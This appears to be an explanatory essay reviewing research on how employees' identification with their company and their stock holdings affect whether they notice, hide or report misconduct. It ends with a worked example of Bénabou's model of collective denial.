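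The result also offers only limited reassurance to people outside the company. Identification made students more willing to object to harm to the group, but not to harm to individuals in it. A company can make money for years from a practice that injures its customers or neighbors, and loyal employees might not see it as harming the company until someone sues. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't cover harm to outsiders.

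The students were only predicting what they would do. Packer and Chasteen's last study measured the opinions that people posted in what they believed was an online chat room, and found the same pattern. In a separate study, Packer used this method with 33 students at Ohio State University, who read three messages in favor of drinking, supposedly from fellow students, and replied to one. About a third disagreed with the message. Identification made no clear difference, as he expected, because nothing in that study had prompted the students to think of drinking as harmful to the university. He acknowledges that dissenting in a fairly anonymous chat room carries little risk. An employee who tells a plant manager that the inspection schedule is dangerous takes a greater risk.

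Other tests have used groups closer to everyday life. *Loyal rebels?* (Dahling and Gutworth, 2017) describes a test on a university's recreational soccer teams, where players who identified strongly with their team were more likely to object if it had set an unambitious goal. In another test, strongly identified Republicans were more willing to defend the Affordable Care Act to other Republicans if they saw a conflict with the party's position and were anxious about its future.

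### Well-meant rule-breaking at work

Dahling and Gutworth also tested the model in the workplace, where people can lose their jobs for dissenting. They asked 102 students with part-time jobs how strongly they identified with their employer and how much they disagreed with its rules. One statement about the rules was "This organization could be so much better if it followed different rules or norms." The students also reported how often they broke rules for good reasons, such as solving a customer's problem.

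Overall, identification was unrelated to this kind of rule-breaking (a correlation of −0.07). But among students who saw a lot of conflict with the rules, each extra point on the seven-point identification scale was associated with an increase of about 0.23 points in rule-breaking on a five-point scale. Among those who saw little conflict, identification was not clearly related to rule-breaking. In a later study of working adults, which measured rule-breaking after a delay, identification predicted rule-breaking only among people who felt uncomfortable about the conflict.

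The students who identified more strongly were more inclined to act on a conflict, but they also saw less conflict (a correlation of −0.40). If both scores follow a bell curve, about 37 in 100 people in the more identified half see more conflict than the typical employee, compared with 63 in 100 in the less identified half.

Neither questionnaire fits Ruth's situation very well. While developing the normative conflict scale, Dahling and Gutworth dropped two statements that didn't fit well with the others, one about rules that are dangerous to follow and one about rules that encourage immoral behavior. The scale therefore mostly measures whether people think the rules are wasteful or hold the organization back.

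Breaking a rule quietly is also different from objecting to it. An engineer who skips a seemingly pointless part of an inspection to save the company money could report this on the questionnaire as departing from a dysfunctional procedure to solve a problem. Dahling and Gutworth's definition of constructive deviance requires the act to meet broader ethical standards, but employees answering the questionnaire judge that for themselves. Some of what it counts as loyal dissent could be what other researchers count as unethical acts on the employer's behalf.

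Jung and Choi (2025), in *Voices of Loyal Members*, measured speaking up more directly. They surveyed cadets at a South Korean military academy and about two weeks later asked a randomly chosen peer of each cadet how often that cadet spoke up with suggestions and disagreements. Among the 442 cadets with complete answers, those who identified more strongly with the academy spoke up more (a standardized effect of 0.28), after adjusting for how well they got on with their commander and how much support they felt from the academy. Because peers did the rating, cadets couldn't produce this result just by describing themselves favorably.

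Strong identifiers may also speak up because it is less risky for them. Among cadets who identified strongly, those who spoke up more got better performance ratings from their supervisors, while weak identifiers got no clear benefit from speaking up. The academy officially encourages cadets to speak up, through online bulletin boards and regular meetings, so these results may not apply to a company where managers punish complaints.

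Even employees who identify strongly with their organization may wait a long time to raise a problem they have seen. According to Jung and Choi, the normative conflict model predicts that they will stay uneasily silent until their discomfort becomes overwhelming, because they would suffer most if the group rejected them. This delay may do little harm in a dispute over canteen prices, but a corroding storage tank could leak before the employee speaks up.

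### The black sheep effect

Groups can also be hard on members who misbehave. In 1988 the psychologists José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens reported a pattern they called the black sheep effect. Belgian students rated likable Belgian students more favorably than likable North African students, as one would expect if people favor their own group, but they rated unlikable Belgians less favorably than unlikable North Africans.

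One explanation, from social identity theory, is that members want to think well of their group, and a member's bad behavior damages that view in a way an outsider's does not. Condemning that member lets them keep thinking well of everyone else. Ruth might be angrier than an outsider would be if a supervisor at her plant faked an inspection record.

This reaction doesn't necessarily make the company safer. Employees who judge a supervisor harshly can still be too lenient toward the organization, because blaming one person can keep everyone from asking who set the schedule that the supervisor was trying to meet.

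Employees may also disagree about who the black sheep is. *Redefining Loyalty*, a paper on political dissenters, reviews research in which groups were most likely to reject deviant members when those members' actions looked selfish or when the group felt insecure about its standing. A company under investigation is insecure in this way. Ruth's colleagues could turn on the supervisor who faked the record or on the engineer who told the inspector about it.

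### When the wrongdoer is on your own team

People who condemn a colleague's behavior don't always report it. Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, studied when they do, using a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. About 9 percent said they had seen or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. In 54 percent of the 2,901 cases they could analyze, the employee had reported the activity to someone with the authority to act. About half the cases involved a member of the employee's own workgroup.

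Bergemann and Aven compared these cases by how cohesive employees thought their workgroup was. They measured this with one statement about whether the group had "a spirit of cooperation and teamwork." The table shows the estimated chance that an employee reported the wrongdoing.

| Wrongdoer | Least cohesive workgroups | Most cohesive workgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the workgroup | 61% | 48% |
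| Someone outside the workgroup | 42% | 59% |

Their explanation is that people in close teams protect their teammates but expect those teammates to support them if they report an outsider. People in divided teams may report a colleague out of rivalry or revenge, and can't count on anyone's help if they accuse an outsider.

Employees described their workgroup after the event, so reporting a teammate could also have damaged the team spirit. To check this, Bergemann and Aven excluded everyone who said that colleagues or managers had reacted to the report, and separately analyzed only reports that had stayed anonymous. The pattern remained in both analyses.

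Bergemann and Aven also ran an experiment in which 294 working adults imagined belonging to a close or a divided team and learning that someone inside or outside it had done wrong. Those who imagined a close team were less willing to report a teammate and more willing to report an outsider. Because participants were assigned at random, the results support Bergemann and Aven's view that cohesion changes people's intentions.

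Workgroup cohesion appeared to have a smaller effect on employees' intentions to report wrongdoing than on their actual reporting, however. The federal survey also asked employees how likely they would be to report various kinds of wrongdoers, and 33,755 answered. Going from the least to the most cohesive workgroup shifted their answers about teammates and outsiders by less than a tenth of a standard deviation each. The two results are not directly comparable, because the analysis of intentions removed each person's general willingness to report. Still, they suggest that hypothetical questions don't always exaggerate what people do.

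Cohesion within a workgroup is different from identification with the whole organization. A close team at Ruth's plant might hide a member's false record from the company, against the company's interests. Bergemann and Aven cite a study of Naval Academy students in which 30 percent had kept quiet about an honor code violation they had witnessed, out of loyalty to their peers. *Omertà in intragroup cheating* (2023) argues that people also hold back from reporting others when they have broken rules themselves. If everyone on the team has signed a late inspection record at some point, nobody is in a good position to complain.

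The severity of the wrongdoing also affects whether employees report it. In the federal survey, employees reported wrongdoing more often when it was costly or frequent. According to SF Magazine's *Strong team identity and internal whistleblowing*, people are more likely to report misconduct when it causes physical harm than when the harm is economic or psychological.

None of this shows that loyal employees will go to a regulator. Bergemann and Aven counted telling a supervisor as a report, just as they counted telling the police or a newspaper. They note that the vast majority of whistleblowers report internally, and that those who go outside have generally tried that first without success. Many researchers therefore see whistleblowing as an act of loyalty to the organization. That description fits an employee who tells the plant manager about a bad tank better than one who tells a reporter.

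Direct research on identification and reporting has produced mixed results. Dahling and Gutworth list studies that found a positive, a negative or no relationship between identification and well-meant deviance, a category that includes some whistleblowing. In Kennedy and Anderson's experiment on rank, high-ranking people objected less. This adds to the evidence for a negative relationship, but it is only weak evidence that identification was the reason.

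### Auditors and their clients

A second loyalty, such as to a profession with its own rules, can give an employee a better standard for judging their employer. Auditors are a useful test because they must judge a client's accounts impartially even though they spend months among its staff and the client pays their firm.

Bamber and Iyer (2007) surveyed practicing auditors and found that they identify with their clients. Auditors were more willing to accept a client's position in an accounting dispute if they identified more strongly with the client, and less willing if they identified more strongly with their profession. In an experiment, Bauer (2015) found that auditors with a stronger client identity agreed more with the client's preferred accounting treatment, and that reminding them of their professional identity reduced this effect.

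These results suggest that the same person can judge a case differently depending on which group membership they have in mind. Ruth might see a postponed inspection as a sensible saving when she thinks as a plant manager, and as a breach of duty when she thinks as an engineer. A company could use this by having engineers sign inspection records under their professional license. But the effect of a reminder given just before a decision may wear off by the next budget meeting, and members of a profession have their own interests to protect.

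Auditors also have to decide whether to report what they find. *Does group cohesion moderate auditors' whistleblowing intentions* surveyed 226 external auditors in 54 teams. Their intention to report irregularities was related to nearly all the personal characteristics in the study, which included commitment to independence and a sense of personal responsibility for reporting. The survey measured intentions rather than actual reporting, and auditors' knowledge of which answer their profession expects may have influenced their responses.

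### After the oil spill

Doubt about a late inspection makes it easy for employees to excuse the company. Excusing BP was much harder for its employees after April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that lasted for months. Petriglieri (2015) interviewed BP executives during and after the spill to find out what happened to their attachment to the company.

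The spill made executives question whether they still wanted to be identified with BP, and left them with mixed feelings about the company. Some came to identify with it again, and others detached themselves. Petriglieri describes repair as something the executives and the company had to do together, so a statement from headquarters was not enough. The study used interviews at one company, so it can describe how attachment broke down and recovered there, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

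Renewed identification with a company can be good or bad for safety. An executive who helps redesign the company's drilling procedures may identify with it again because the company has improved, while one who only hears that the contractors were to blame may do so even though nothing has changed. Both would report strong identification in surveys taken a few years later.

Outside work, too, people who disagree with a group's norms tend to identify with the group less. *Religious Norms, Norm Conflict* (2021) found this pattern in a survey of 400 people of several faiths. Those who challenged a norm of their religion didn't identify with the religion any less as a result, but they had lower well-being. If the same is true at work, managers are probably wrong to assume that every employee who criticizes the organization is close to leaving.

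Employees who turn against a company may not become whistleblowers. Vadera and Pratt (2013), in *Love, Hate, Ambivalence, or Indifference?*, propose that people who identify too strongly with an organization are prone to crimes meant to help it, such as misreporting its finances, while people who define themselves against it are prone to crimes meant to harm it, such as sabotage. They did not test this theory, but it suggests that an employer can't solve loyal wrongdoing just by making employees care less about the company.

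### Noticing a problem and raising it

Identified employees defend their employer in some studies and challenge it in others. Both findings can be right because the studies test different parts of the same process. Identification may make employees slower to see a problem, but more likely to raise it inside the company once they have seen it.

| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dahling and Gutworth | Seeing a conflict with the employer's rules | Strong identifiers saw less conflict |
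| Bükün | Seeing a conflict when the group's image is at risk | No clear difference by identification |
| Packer | Willingness to object to a harm the researcher pointed out | Strong identifiers were more willing if the harm was to the group |
| Dahling and Gutworth | Acting on a conflict with the rules | Strong identifiers broke more rules for good reasons |
| Bergemann and Aven | Reporting wrongdoing already seen | Close teams reported teammates less and outsiders more |

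The evidence on whether identified employees notice problems is weaker. Packer suggested that identification may make people more vigilant about threats to their group. Bükün (2021), in *The Role of Emotions and Group Identification in Decision to Dissent*, tested a related idea on 362 employees and 282 students of a Turkish university. People who thought a norm damaged the university's image saw more conflict with it, but this link was not clearly stronger among those who identified more. Dahling and Gutworth's results suggest that identified employees notice fewer problems, but thinking well of the rules may also lead people to identify.

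Ethical managers might unintentionally make employees less likely to object. *The double-edged sword effect of ethical leadership on constructive deviance* proposes that ethical leaders weaken normative conflict, partly by improving the rules and partly by giving the rules more authority. Better rules leave employees less to object to, but if engineers accept a schedule because they respect their manager, they may be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

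In an invented example, 100 strongly identified and 100 weakly identified employees work near the same faulty tank. Thirty of the strong identifiers notice the fault and 18 of them (60 percent) raise it, while 60 of the weak identifiers notice it and 18 of them (30 percent) raise it. A researcher who counted complaints would conclude that identification makes no difference, but one who surveyed only those who noticed the fault would conclude that it doubles the chance of speaking up.

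Under these numbers, the company would gain most by helping its loyal employees notice the fault. If independent inspections or sensor readings made 60 of them aware of it, they would raise 36 complaints instead of 18. Encouraging them to speak up would achieve less, since most of them don't know the fault exists.

No one has followed the same employees from a real hazard through noticing it to raising it, so this account remains a plausible interpretation of separate studies. It would also explain how one person can both criticize and defend their employer. Ruth could tell head office on Friday that the late inspections have to stop, then tell her cousin on Saturday that the newspaper is biased against the company. An inspector who heard only what she says in public would not know that she had objected internally.

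## Does owning company stock make employees quieter about misconduct?

Suppose Ruth owns $200,000 of her company's shares. If she tells an inspector about the late tank inspections and the news gets out, the share price may fall and she will lose money. She might therefore keep quiet about a problem she sees. Owning the shares might also lead her to sincerely believe the tanks are fine. A large enough reward could persuade her to report a problem she knows about, but not one she doesn't believe exists. Researchers have looked for silence mostly in company records, and for changed beliefs mostly in the laboratory.

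### More options, fewer whistleblowers

Many companies pay staff partly in stock options. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually after a waiting period (vesting). Someone with options to buy 1,000 shares at $20 gains $10,000 if the shares trade at $30, and nothing if they trade at $20 or below. Companies that falsify their accounts usually do so to look more successful, which raises the share price. Employees with options therefore profit from the fraud as long as it stays hidden.

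Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied whether stock options keep ordinary employees quiet. They identified misreporting companies from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011. The sample covered 784 lawsuits against 663 companies, according to *CFO*, a trade publication for finance executives. Between the start of the violation and its discovery, these companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49 percent of their shares, compared with 1.62 percent at similar companies. They also granted more in this period than in years without violations.

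Among the misreporting companies, those with an employee whistleblower had granted options on 1.37 percent of their shares during the violation, compared with 2.44 percent at those without one. Call and colleagues conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a financial reason to keep quiet.

For a typical employee, that reason to stay silent may be fairly weak. If a company with 100 million shares gave its 5,000 employees equal numbers of options, each would have options on 488 shares if the grants covered 2.44 percent of the company's shares, and on 274 if they covered 1.37 percent. If exposing the fraud took $10 off the value of each option, an employee with the larger grant would lose only $2,140 more. Someone who could be fired for reporting already has much more to lose. But companies don't hand out options evenly, and the accountants who see the false figures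 may receive far more than the average.

In a published reply to Call and colleagues, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and asked for research to rule out other explanations. Sloan suggested two. Companies that are short of cash may pay staff in options because they can't afford higher salaries, and may also be more tempted to make their accounts look better. Or a company may first inflate its share price, then pay staff in the overpriced equity. Managers need not be buying anyone's silence in either case. Options would also be a wasteful way to buy it, since most of the employees who receive them know nothing about the accounts.

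Sloan's two explanations account better for why misreporting companies grant more options than for why those that grant the most have the fewest whistleblowers. But other differences between companies could explain the second finding. A young, fast-growing company may grant many options and also attract staff who believe in it, and their enthusiasm, rather than the options, may keep them from complaining. On the other hand, the sample includes only misreporting that led to a lawsuit. If options kept employees so quiet at some companies that the truth never came out, the sample omits those companies and the real effect is larger than it looks.

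### Employees who help improve the numbers

Employees with options could also contribute to misleading reporting, not just keep quiet about it. In *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) studied companies in general, not only those accused of fraud. Their sample covered 9,508 firm-years (one company in one year) from 2004 to 2016. When ordinary employees' options increased, so did earnings management, which means using accounting judgments or business decisions to give a misleading picture of a company's performance.

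The increase came from business decisions, such as selling to customers on overly generous credit or making more goods than the company could sell. Overproduction raises reported profit because it spreads fixed costs over more units. If a factory costs $1 million a year to run and makes 100,000 units, each unit carries $10 of that cost. If it makes 125,000, each carries $8. A company that sells 100,000 units either way will report $200,000 more profit in the second case, even though 25,000 units are unsold. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that ordinary employees have more opportunity than executives to raise earnings in these ways because they work closer to the business processes.

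Holderness and colleagues also tested Sloan's two explanations. They found some evidence that a shortage of cash affected how many options a company granted that year, but neither explanation accounted for the link with earnings management. The link was stronger in companies with fewer employees, where each person's work has more effect on the share price, and weaker in companies with more independent boards.

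This makes it more likely that options affect what employees do, but Holderness and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell who started the earnings management. A factory manager may overproduce to raise the share price or because an executive ordered it. Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022), in *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality*, studied the accounting staff who help prepare financial reports. They found that these employees' incentives were more strongly related to the quality of the reports where senior executives had stronger incentives to misreport. Staff incentives may therefore matter most when executives also want better numbers. None of this research tests whether an employee who spots a fraud reports it.

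### It depends on when you can sell

Owning shares can also give employees a reason to speak up, because an unfixed problem may cost them more later. Suppose that reporting the late inspections would prevent any leak but lower the price of Ruth's shares by 10 percent, costing her $20,000. If she says nothing, there is a 5 percent chance each year of a leak that would halve the price and cost her $100,000. If she can sell in a year, silence costs her $5,000 on average, so she is financially better off keeping quiet. If she has to hold the shares for ten years, the chance of a leak is about 40 percent and silence costs her about $40,000 on average, so she is financially better off reporting the problem.

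*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions to Blow the Whistle* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) reports an experiment comparing restricted stock, which its owner can't sell freely until certain conditions are met, with unrestricted stock. Restricted stock could make managers more likely to report misconduct when large rewards for whistleblowing were available, but without such rewards it could make whistleblowing systems less effective.

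One possible reason is that managers with restricted stock can't sell before the bad news comes out, so they expect to take the full loss unless a reward makes up for it. With a large enough reward, they may have the most to gain from stopping the fraud early. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 already offers such rewards. Someone who reports a securities violation can receive between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties the regulator collects. On a $10 million penalty, that is at least $1 million, far more than most employees would lose on their shares.

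In the working paper *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson also found that a more valuable stake doesn't always make people quieter. They asked 211 participants to imagine discovering a fraud, and varied whether their stock options would vest soon and whether the options were currently worth anything. Participants with valuable options were more willing to report the fraud than those with worthless ones if the options would vest soon, but less willing if the options would vest much later.

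Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with valuable options about to vest want to stop the damage quickly, while people with nothing at stake for years have time to think about what is right. They also found that half of the participants who held stock options in real life said they would sell their stock if they discovered a fraud and had the chance, which would be illegal insider trading. Some may have been so willing to report because they planned to sell first. People who scored higher on self-interest were also more willing to report, although Steele, Rees and Berry found in their meta-analysis that more self-interested people are more willing to lie for an employer.

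In both experiments, participants were aware of the wrongdoing in an imagined case and said what they would do. The results are evidence about whether people would stay silent, but they can't show whether a stake would have kept anyone from noticing the problem.

### Farmers and bakers

*Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) tested whether a financial stake changes beliefs. In the experiment, 145 Oxford students saw charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price, which always fell between £4,000 and £16,000. In half of the sessions they played farmers, who earned more if the price was high, and in the other half they played bakers, who earned more if it was low. In most sessions, each £1,000 of profit in the game was worth £1 in real money. Both groups saw the same charts and could earn a bonus for accurate predictions, and their predictions did not affect their profit as farmers or bakers.

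Students playing farmers predicted prices that were £452 higher on average (95 percent confidence interval roughly £211 to £693), a gap of about 4 percent of the possible price range. The role a student played accounted for about 2 percent of the variance in predictions after removing differences between charts. Identification accounted for a similar share of the variance in how much employees defended their employer to a cousin.

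The table shows how the gap changed with the conditions.

| Condition | Farmers' average prediction minus bakers' |
|---|---|
| Accuracy bonus of up to £1 | £298 |
| Accuracy bonus of up to £2 | £569 |
| Accuracy bonus of up to £5 | £645 |
| Charts with less uncertainty | £269 |
| Charts with more uncertainty | £635 |
| Half the usual stake | £260 |
| Usual stake | £495 |

The bonus results help distinguish two theories of wishful thinking. In one, people choose how much to deceive themselves by weighing the pleasure of anticipating good news against the consequences of being wrong. In the version Mayraz tested, a bonus five times as large should shrink the bias to a fifth. The data contradicted this prediction, and the apparent increase in bias in the table could easily be chance.

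In the other theory, which Mayraz developed, people don't make this trade-off, and their forecasts simply drift toward what would benefit them:

shift in forecast = optimism × stake × uncertainty

In the equation, optimism is a fixed trait of the person, the stake is how much the person's payoff changes with the price, and uncertainty is the variance of their beliefs about the price. The cost of a wrong forecast is not included. The results for uncertainty fit this theory, but they also fit the other one. The results for the stake were in the direction this theory predicts, but only 26 students had the smaller stake, and the difference was not statistically significant. An employee with most of their savings in company shares has a much larger stake than a student with a few pounds, and the experiment can't show how much larger the employee's bias would be.

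Students who wanted to protect themselves against bad luck had a reason to predict the opposite of what they hoped for, because they would then win the bonus if the price went against them. Thirteen students admitted to deliberately shading their predictions, and Mayraz excluded them. Including them reduces the gap to £390. Other students may have thought the price was unpredictable and entered a number they liked. But the gap was larger among students who were more confident in their predictions, which makes that explanation less likely.

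Mayraz assigned roles to whole sessions rather than to individual students, and there were only 12 sessions. If students who signed up for the same session resembled each other, the confidence interval is too narrow. Mayraz called for other researchers to repeat the experiment, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on this experiment alone.

The students had no attachment to wheat farming or baking, and the price didn't reflect on them personally. So if the result is right, money can bias beliefs even without identification. This is a problem for research on employees, because a favorable opinion of an employer that looks like loyalty could come from owning its shares. It could also help explain why the mortgage managers bought bigger homes just before the crash.

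Outside the laboratory, people usually choose what they have a financial stake in. Mayraz cites a 1968 study in which racetrack bettors were more confident in their horse after placing a bet. They stood to win money if the horse won, but a loss would also have shown that they had chosen badly. Employees who accept shares instead of a higher salary are in a similar position, because bad news about the company hurts both their savings and their opinion of their own judgment.

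If wishful thinking doesn't shrink as mistakes become more expensive, threatening Ruth with a fine for misjudging the tanks would do little to correct her. Measuring the thickness of the tank walls should work better, because it reduces the uncertainty that allows wishful thinking. Mayraz notes, however, that experts often disagree about important decisions even when well informed, so a lot of uncertainty may remain.

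### Does owning shares make people identify with the company?

Owning shares could also affect employees' judgment indirectly, by making the company feel more like part of who they are. *Employee Ownership, Employee Attitudes, and Firm Performance*, a review of 25 studies of employees' attitudes and behavior, reports that employees who own part of their company tend to be more committed to it, with mixed results for satisfaction and motivation. *The Effects of Employee Ownership on Organizational Identification, Employee Job Attitudes, and Organizational Performance* examined identification rather than just commitment, in an early study of a trucking company that most of its employees had recently bought. Its data suggested that many of the proposed links between ownership and outcomes like identification were plausible, but a single company can't show how common those links are.

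Having a say may matter more than the amount of money. *The Effects of Employee Ownership on Employee Attitudes* reports a survey of 181 employees at a firm that had introduced an ownership plan. Employees with more valuable stakes were more satisfied with the plan, but the value of the stake was unrelated to the other attitudes measured. Employees who felt that ownership gave them influence were also more satisfied with the plan, and perceived influence had other benefits as well. A survey of 181 people would miss a true correlation of 0.1 about three times in four, so the value of the stake could still have a small effect on those other attitudes.

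People can also feel that something is theirs without owning any of it. *Psychological Ownership*, a meta-analysis of 141 studies, links this feeling to having control over the thing, knowing it well and having invested in it. After nineteen years, Ruth could feel that the plant is hers even if she holds no shares, while a new employee with a large option grant might not feel that way.

Employees may also buy company stock because they are already attached to the company. *Does Employee Ownership Affect Attitudes and Behaviors?* (2015), which uses more than 40,000 employee surveys, points out that employees who buy their company's stock may have had better attitudes to begin with. It distinguishes this from the effects of being an owner at all and of owning more stock. In *I am therefore I own*, Paterson and Welbourne ask whether an employee's identity affects the decision to join a stock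 purchase plan. If attached employees buy more shares, that alone could explain the link between ownership and attachment. Stock grants that go automatically to every employee avoid this problem, but people may still join a company because they like both its mission and its shares.

Employees who own company stock are probably somewhat more attached to their employer, but there is little evidence that a larger stake makes them much more attached. A large stake and strong identification are therefore better treated as separate influences on judgment, though some employees have both.

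### Do money and loyalty add up?

Suppose 10 of every 100 employees who neither own shares nor identify strongly with the company would hide a bad inspection result, and either owning shares or identifying strongly would alone raise this to 20. If the two effects add, 30 of every 100 employees with both would hide it. If they multiply, 40 would. If they substitute for each other, the figure would stay close to 20, because an employee who has one is hardly affected by the other.

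The best evidence for substitution comes from chief executives. In *Me or We*, Boivie, Lange and colleagues (2011) studied agency costs, the costs to a company when its managers pursue their own interests at its expense. Chief executives who identified more strongly with their company imposed lower agency costs. Independent boards, which are supposed to keep these costs down, made less difference when the chief executive identified strongly.

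*Me Or We* (Boivie, Lange and colleagues, 2009), an earlier conference version, used surveys and company records from 793 large American firms. It measured agency costs by chief executives' personal use of company aircraft and by expansion into unrelated businesses. Financial incentives tied to the company's interests reduced both, but less among chief executives who identified strongly with their company. A chief executive who already avoids personal flights on the company jet has less room to improve when given shares.

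But using the company jet for a vacation harms the company, whereas hiding a leak may seem to help it. A chief executive who would never misuse the jet might therefore hide a leak out of loyalty. The finding suggests that chief executives who identify strongly with their company are less likely to cheat shareholders, but not that they are less likely to hide a leak from the plant's neighbors.

Abernethy, Bouwens and Kroos (2017), in *Organization identity and earnings manipulation*, study misconduct closer to the kind outsiders would care about. Managers whose pay depended on performance manipulated earnings more, but those among them who identified with the firm did less of it for their own advantage. Identification seems to weaken the effect of money here rather than add to it. An earlier version of the research, *Identity and incentives* (2012), used data from financial controllers, who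 oversee a company's accounts.

*Earnings Management in Response to Fair Treatment*, a dissertation based on a survey of 123 accountants, found a different result when manipulating earnings would benefit the organization. Accountants who identified more strongly with the organization were more willing to do so, although the link was weaker among those who saw being moral as an important part of their identity. The two results are compatible if identification makes people less willing to cheat their company but more willing to cheat on its behalf, as the research on lying and stealing at work also suggested.

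Owning shares makes these two kinds of cheating harder to tell apart, because a manager who hides a fault to protect the share price can feel loyal and get richer at the same time. Money and identification then both encourage the manager to hide the fault, and their effects could well add up or multiply, but neither the research on chief executives nor the research on earnings manipulation tested this.

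Boivie et al. and Abernethy et al. each measured both identification and financial incentives. But they studied what managers did, not how dangerous they thought the company's work was or whether they thought its conduct was wrong.

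## How can shared stakes spread denial among colleagues?

Ruth works with people who own the same shares she does and may feel just as strongly about the company. If they ignore a warning about the plant, they put her savings and reputation at risk along with their own. Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, built a mathematical model of how this could lead her to ignore the warning too, even if nobody threatens or persuades her.

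### A shared project and a bad report

Suppose Ruth's company plans to introduce a new high-pressure process. Everyone at the plant reads the same engineering report on it, which contains either good news or bad news. Each employee can accept bad news or suppress it, for instance by finding reasons to distrust the report. Each then decides whether to work on the project, and later the project pays off or does harm. What Ruth eventually gets from it is

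U = θ × [α × e + (1 − α) × E]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U | Ruth's eventual payoff from the project |
| θ (theta) | The project's value, which is higher after good news than after bad news |
| e | Ruth's effort: 1 if she works on the project, 0 if she doesn't |
| E | Her colleagues' average effort, from 0 to 1 |
| α (alpha) | The weight on her own effort |
| 1 − α | The weight on her colleagues' effort, which measures how much she depends on them |

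If five people share a project's results equally, each has a weight of 0.2 on their own effort and 0.8 on their colleagues' effort. The value θ can be negative, in which case the project does harm and more effort increases the harm.

Ruth also has feelings about the project before she knows how it turns out. Economists call this anticipatory utility, meaning the pleasure of looking forward to something good or the dread of something bad. Counting these feelings, her total is

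total = U + s × (the U she expects) − c × e

Here c is the burden of her effort and s is how much hope and dread matter to her. If s were zero, she would gain nothing by fooling herself. If s is high, a false hope is worth more to her, but it leads her to work on a project that will hurt her. Bénabou also includes a mental burden from suppressing news and lets people care less about later payoffs, but the example below leaves out both.

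### When colleagues look away

Suppose nine out of ten such reports contain good news. The project is worth 10 points after good news and −10 after bad news, and effort subtracts 1 point. Let s be 0.5. Ruth's payoff depends equally on her own effort and her colleagues' effort. This time the report contains bad news.

If everyone accepts it, nobody works on the project, and Ruth has nothing to dread. If she accepts it but her colleagues don't, they go ahead and she loses 5 points (0.5 × 10). She expects this loss, and dreading it takes away another 2.5 points, for a total of −7.5.

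If she suppresses the report as they do, she works on the project and loses the full 10 points, plus 1 for her effort. Until the loss comes, she is hopeful, but she puts the chance that the project is good at only 90 percent because she knows that she tends to suppress bad news. She therefore expects 8 points, and looking forward to them is worth 4. Her total is −7, slightly better than if she had faced the truth.

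The table shows these totals, and what happens if the weight on her colleagues' effort rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

| Who suppresses the bad news | Ruth's total, weight 0.5 | Ruth's total, weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ruth | −1 | 2 |
| Everyone except Ruth | −7.5 | −12 |
| Everyone | −7 | −7 |

With a weight of 0.5, Ruth does best by copying her colleagues, whether they are realistic or in denial. Either attitude therefore persists once the group shares it, even though denial leaves everyone 7 points worse off. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion".

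With a weight of 0.8, a realist whose colleagues are in denial suffers 4 points of dread instead of 2.5. A realist among realists still has nothing to dread. But Ruth now bears only a fifth of the harm from her own mistaken effort, so she is better off suppressing the news whatever her colleagues do, and the group can't stay realistic. If her payoff depended only on her own effort, she would accept the report, since suppressing it would leave her with −6.

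A more serious danger can end the denial. If the bad project lost 20 points instead of 10, Ruth would do better to face the truth with a weight of 0.5, even if all her colleagues were in denial (−15 against −17.5), but with a weight of 0.8 she would still suppress it (−17.5 against −24). Bénabou finds that when people depend closely enough on each other, worse news can even lead a realistic group into denial.

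Colleagues' optimism has the opposite effect if their work is still useful after bad news. Suppose the project were then worth 1 point. Colleagues who carried on regardless would give Ruth half a point to look forward to, which would make the bad news easier to accept. Optimism can also help such a team by getting people to work harder. In *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024) used easy and hard quizzes to change people's confidence in their own ability before a team task. Overconfident people put in more effort, and their teams earned more.

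### Two ways to depend on colleagues

Owning shares makes Ruth more dependent on her colleagues, because the shares' value depends on what everyone at the company does and her own work hardly affects it. A company pension does the same, as do skills that are useful to only one employer. Bénabou reports that Enron employees held on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in company stock before it collapsed. They could have sold at almost any time, but most never did. At the investment bank Bear Stearns, employees held 30 percent of the stock until the last day. Employees at both companies may have kept their shares because they believed in the company, but some may have put off the decision or worried about looking disloyal.

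Bénabou names social identity as another source of interdependence, along with altruism and family ties. An employee who cares how colleagues fare will suffer from their mistakes even without owning any shares. Identification is broader than this concern for colleagues, because it also includes feeling ashamed when the company does something wrong. Such shame would work in a similar way, because Ruth could feel it over a leak that other people caused.

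The model suggests that shared financial stakes and loyalty to colleagues may together cause denial even when neither would alone. With the numbers above, a group stays realistic if the weight on colleagues is below about 0.47. Between 0.47 and 0.60 it can end up either realistic or in denial, and above 0.60 it ends up in denial. Suppose Ruth has nine colleagues, and their shares alone would give each of them a weight of 0.40. If instead they owned no shares but put 40 percent of their concern on how the others fare, the weight would be about 0.38. Neither is enough to cause denial. If both applied, the weight would be about 0.61, and the group would end up in denial. The exact limits depend on invented numbers.

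### Why beliefs follow the boss

Bénabou also considers organizations in which some people's decisions matter more than others'. Ruth could lose her job if the chief executive insists on a dangerous process, while her own misplaced enthusiasm would do the chief executive little harm. Ruth's willingness to face bad news therefore depends heavily on the chief executive, but not the other way round.

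If the chief executive accepts the report, the company will probably stop the project, and Ruth can bear to accept it too. If the chief executive dismisses it, Ruth faces a disaster she can't prevent and has more reason to look away. Under some conditions in the model, workers always follow a manager who is fully realistic or fully in denial. They do this sincerely, even if nobody would punish them for disagreeing.

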